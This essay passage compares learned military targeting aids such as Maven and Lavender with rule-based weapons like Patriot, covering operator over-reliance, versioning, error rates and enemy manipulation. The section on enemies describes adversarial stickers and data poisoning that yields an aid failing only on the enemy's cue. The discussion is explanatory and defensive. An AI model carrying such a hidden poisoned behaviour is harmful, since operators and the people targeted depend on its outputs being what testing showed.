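A large headquarters could probably find 35 analysts, so the speed alone doesn't prove that nobody checks. But the 18th Airborne Corps became known for using about 20 people to do what had taken more than 2,000 in 2003, and an army that is proud of this may not want to bring the analysts back. In Manson's book, an unnamed officer used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe rapidly agreeing with the algorithm.

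Less information is available about other recent uses. NATO bought its own version of Maven in spring 2025, and Kraus mentions reports that Maven supported the American capture of Venezuela's president in 2026. Manson reports that in summer 2025 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff saw a demonstration of an algorithm that could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. On a boat with only one camera, a drop of sea spray could disrupt tracking.

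None of these sources gives an error rate for the Iranian campaign or explains what operators knew about the aid's weaknesses. ARI writes that the operations produced targeting errors and cites a letter from senators about a bombed school, but it doesn't show that a learned aid caused any of those errors.

### Rules and training data

The older weapons differ from learned aids in several ways that affect what an operator can know:

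| | Rule-based weapon | Learned targeting aid |
|---|---|---|
| Where its behaviour comes from | Rules and thresholds that engineers wrote | Patterns in training data, and thresholds that people set |
| Whether a specification reveals its limits | Often for a single part, seldom for the whole weapon in use | No. The training data suggest where to look, but only tests give error rates |
| Whether failures follow conditions the operator can see | Sometimes. A target's speed is visible, a drifting clock isn't | Sometimes. Snow is visible, a change in who uses a phone isn't |
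| What an update changes | The rule that engineers edited and whatever depends on it | Possibly any answer, including ones that used to be right |
| How often the operator gets feedback | Rarely in combat, because the weapon seldom fires | Many times a day if someone can check the outputs, otherwise almost never |
| What a manual can state | Rules, modes, operating limits and known faults | Test results and known failure patterns for one version |

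Rule-based weapons can be hard to predict too, although the first two rows might suggest that only learned aids are. ARI comes close to drawing that contrast when it describes the behaviour of older weapons as "in principle, fully specifiable" and cautions that learned systems fail without warning. But a specification describes what a weapon will do with a given input, not which inputs it will receive. Patriot and Aegis crews had to deal with a drifting clock, radio interference and broken identification equipment, and they could not have worked out from any single rule what to expect when such problems occurred together. If ten settings or parts can each be in one of two states, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, and a crew will practise only a few of them.

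Rule-based weapons can also end up in surroundings that don't suit their rules, much as Maven's desert algorithms did in the snow. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites an official study of the first 30 days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Patriot batteries had expected heavy missile attacks, but there were only nine, compared with 41,000 aircraft flights. A rule that mistook just one flight in 4,500 for a missile would have produced about as many false missiles as real ones.

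Learned targeting aids differ from older automated weapons in what engineers can do once they suspect a problem. Patriot's engineers could have calculated how long its clock could safely run. Maven's engineers couldn't calculate from the program how much snow it could handle, so they had to collect pictures of snow and count the program's mistakes.

A learned aid's failures are regular enough to teach, because a trained model with fixed parameters will keep making the same kind of mistake until somebody retrains it or changes its settings. "Don't rely on this version in snow" and "find out who has the phone now" are both good instructions. ARI is right that such a system often gives no warning of its own, but the soldiers in Probasco's account noticed the decline without one.

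Users can notice a learned aid's faults partly because it gives them so many outputs to check. A Patriot crew may go through a whole war without firing, while someone using Maven may see hundreds of detections in a shift. Where the images are clear, the Maven user could learn the aid's faults much faster than the crew could learn Patriot's. Lavender's users also saw dozens of outputs a day, but they didn't routinely find out which were wrong.

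Learned aids compare worst with older automated weapons when it comes to updates. Manson says that companies retrained Maven's algorithms overnight during the early fighting in Ukraine, although the overall improvement took time. Nobody can tell from a list of new training images exactly which old answers will change, so strictly speaking an operator's experience applies only to the version it was gained on. If users need about 300 error-free cases to be fairly sure that the failure rate is below 1%, and a new version arrives every 90 days, they would have to check more than three cases a day in each kind of terrain and would finish just as the next version came out.

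Developers can avoid much of this by retesting each version, as Cabrera and colleagues suggest, and telling users which objects it has become worse at recognising.

A manual can be useful without listing every failure. According to the Brookings article, the US Army's manual for Patriot required crews to use manual mode when engaging aircraft after the accidents of 2003. A manual for a learned aid could require a second source of evidence whenever the terrain differs from that in the training data.

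ARI wants every military AI system to come with a standard document that covers its training data, known failures and appropriate uses. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends that units appoint an officer to record system flaws and users' mistakes. The two proposals would work best together, since developers know what they trained the system on and users see how it behaves day to day. Both documents would need a version number on every page.

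### An enemy who studies the system

Enemies in war look for an aid's weaknesses and try to bring them about. The overall error rate is an average over the conditions in which people use the aid:

$$\text{error rate} = \sum_c P(c)\, e(c),$$

where $P(c)$ is how often condition $c$ occurs and $e(c)$ is how often the aid is wrong in that condition. Suppose an aid is wrong about 2% of vehicles in clear air and 60% of vehicles in smoke, and that 5% of the test images contain smoke. Its error rate in the tests is

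$$0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.60 = 4.9\%.$$

An enemy who learns that the aid makes more errors in smoke will create smoke. If 80% of the vehicles are in smoke, the error rate rises to 48.4%, although the aid hasn't changed. An operator who knows about this weakness can still rely on the aid in clear air.

Enemies can also create conditions that nobody has tested. ARI describes experiments in which researchers put tape on a stop sign and an image-recognition system classified it with high confidence as a speed limit sign. It also warns of data poisoning, in which an enemy tampers with the training data so that the aid learns to misidentify certain objects. A poisoned aid could pass every ordinary test and fail only when the enemy wants it to.

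Operators who know that an image classifier responds to patterns in the picture, without understanding what a road sign is for, have a reason to check the sign themselves when they notice odd markings such as strips of tape. A person can still read "stop" through a few strips. Data poisoning is much harder to catch this way because the image may look completely normal.

Ordinary changes in people's behaviour can have a similar effect without any deception. A book by the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit describes a "target machine" much like Lavender. The book lists changing phones every few months and moving house often among the features that could raise a person's rating. In a war, many civilians lose their phones or flee their homes. It isn't publicly known whether Lavender used these features. But an analyst who knew that a system used them could predict that it would raise refugees'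 ratings, even before any such error came to light.

Rule-based weapons can be deceived too, and in one respect more easily, because their behavior is easier to predict. ARI quotes a warning that if people can predict what an autonomous system will do, enemies can manipulate it. A pilot who knows that a ship's gun identifies threats by speed and heading knows how to look harmless. An enemy may have to steal a copy of a learned aid or try many disguises to fool it, but a disguise that fools one copy will probably fool every copy of the same version.

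This makes it risky to write failures down. A document that warns operators that an aid can't recognise tanks under snow would be just as useful to an enemy, who could cover tanks with snow to hide them. Armies will want to keep such lists secret, but tighter secrecy means that fewer operators will see them.

Exercises can teach operators some of this without a long list. The Brookings article recommends adversarial testing, in which people play the enemy and try to make the system fail. Operators who took part would see on their own screens what a successful trick looks like, but they would see only tricks their own side had thought of.

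Operators also need a habit of checking the aid against a source that the same trick is unlikely to fool. If a decoy fools a camera-based aid half the time and a radar one time in five, and the two errors are independent, it will fool both one time in ten. A clever enemy will then try to build decoys that fool both.
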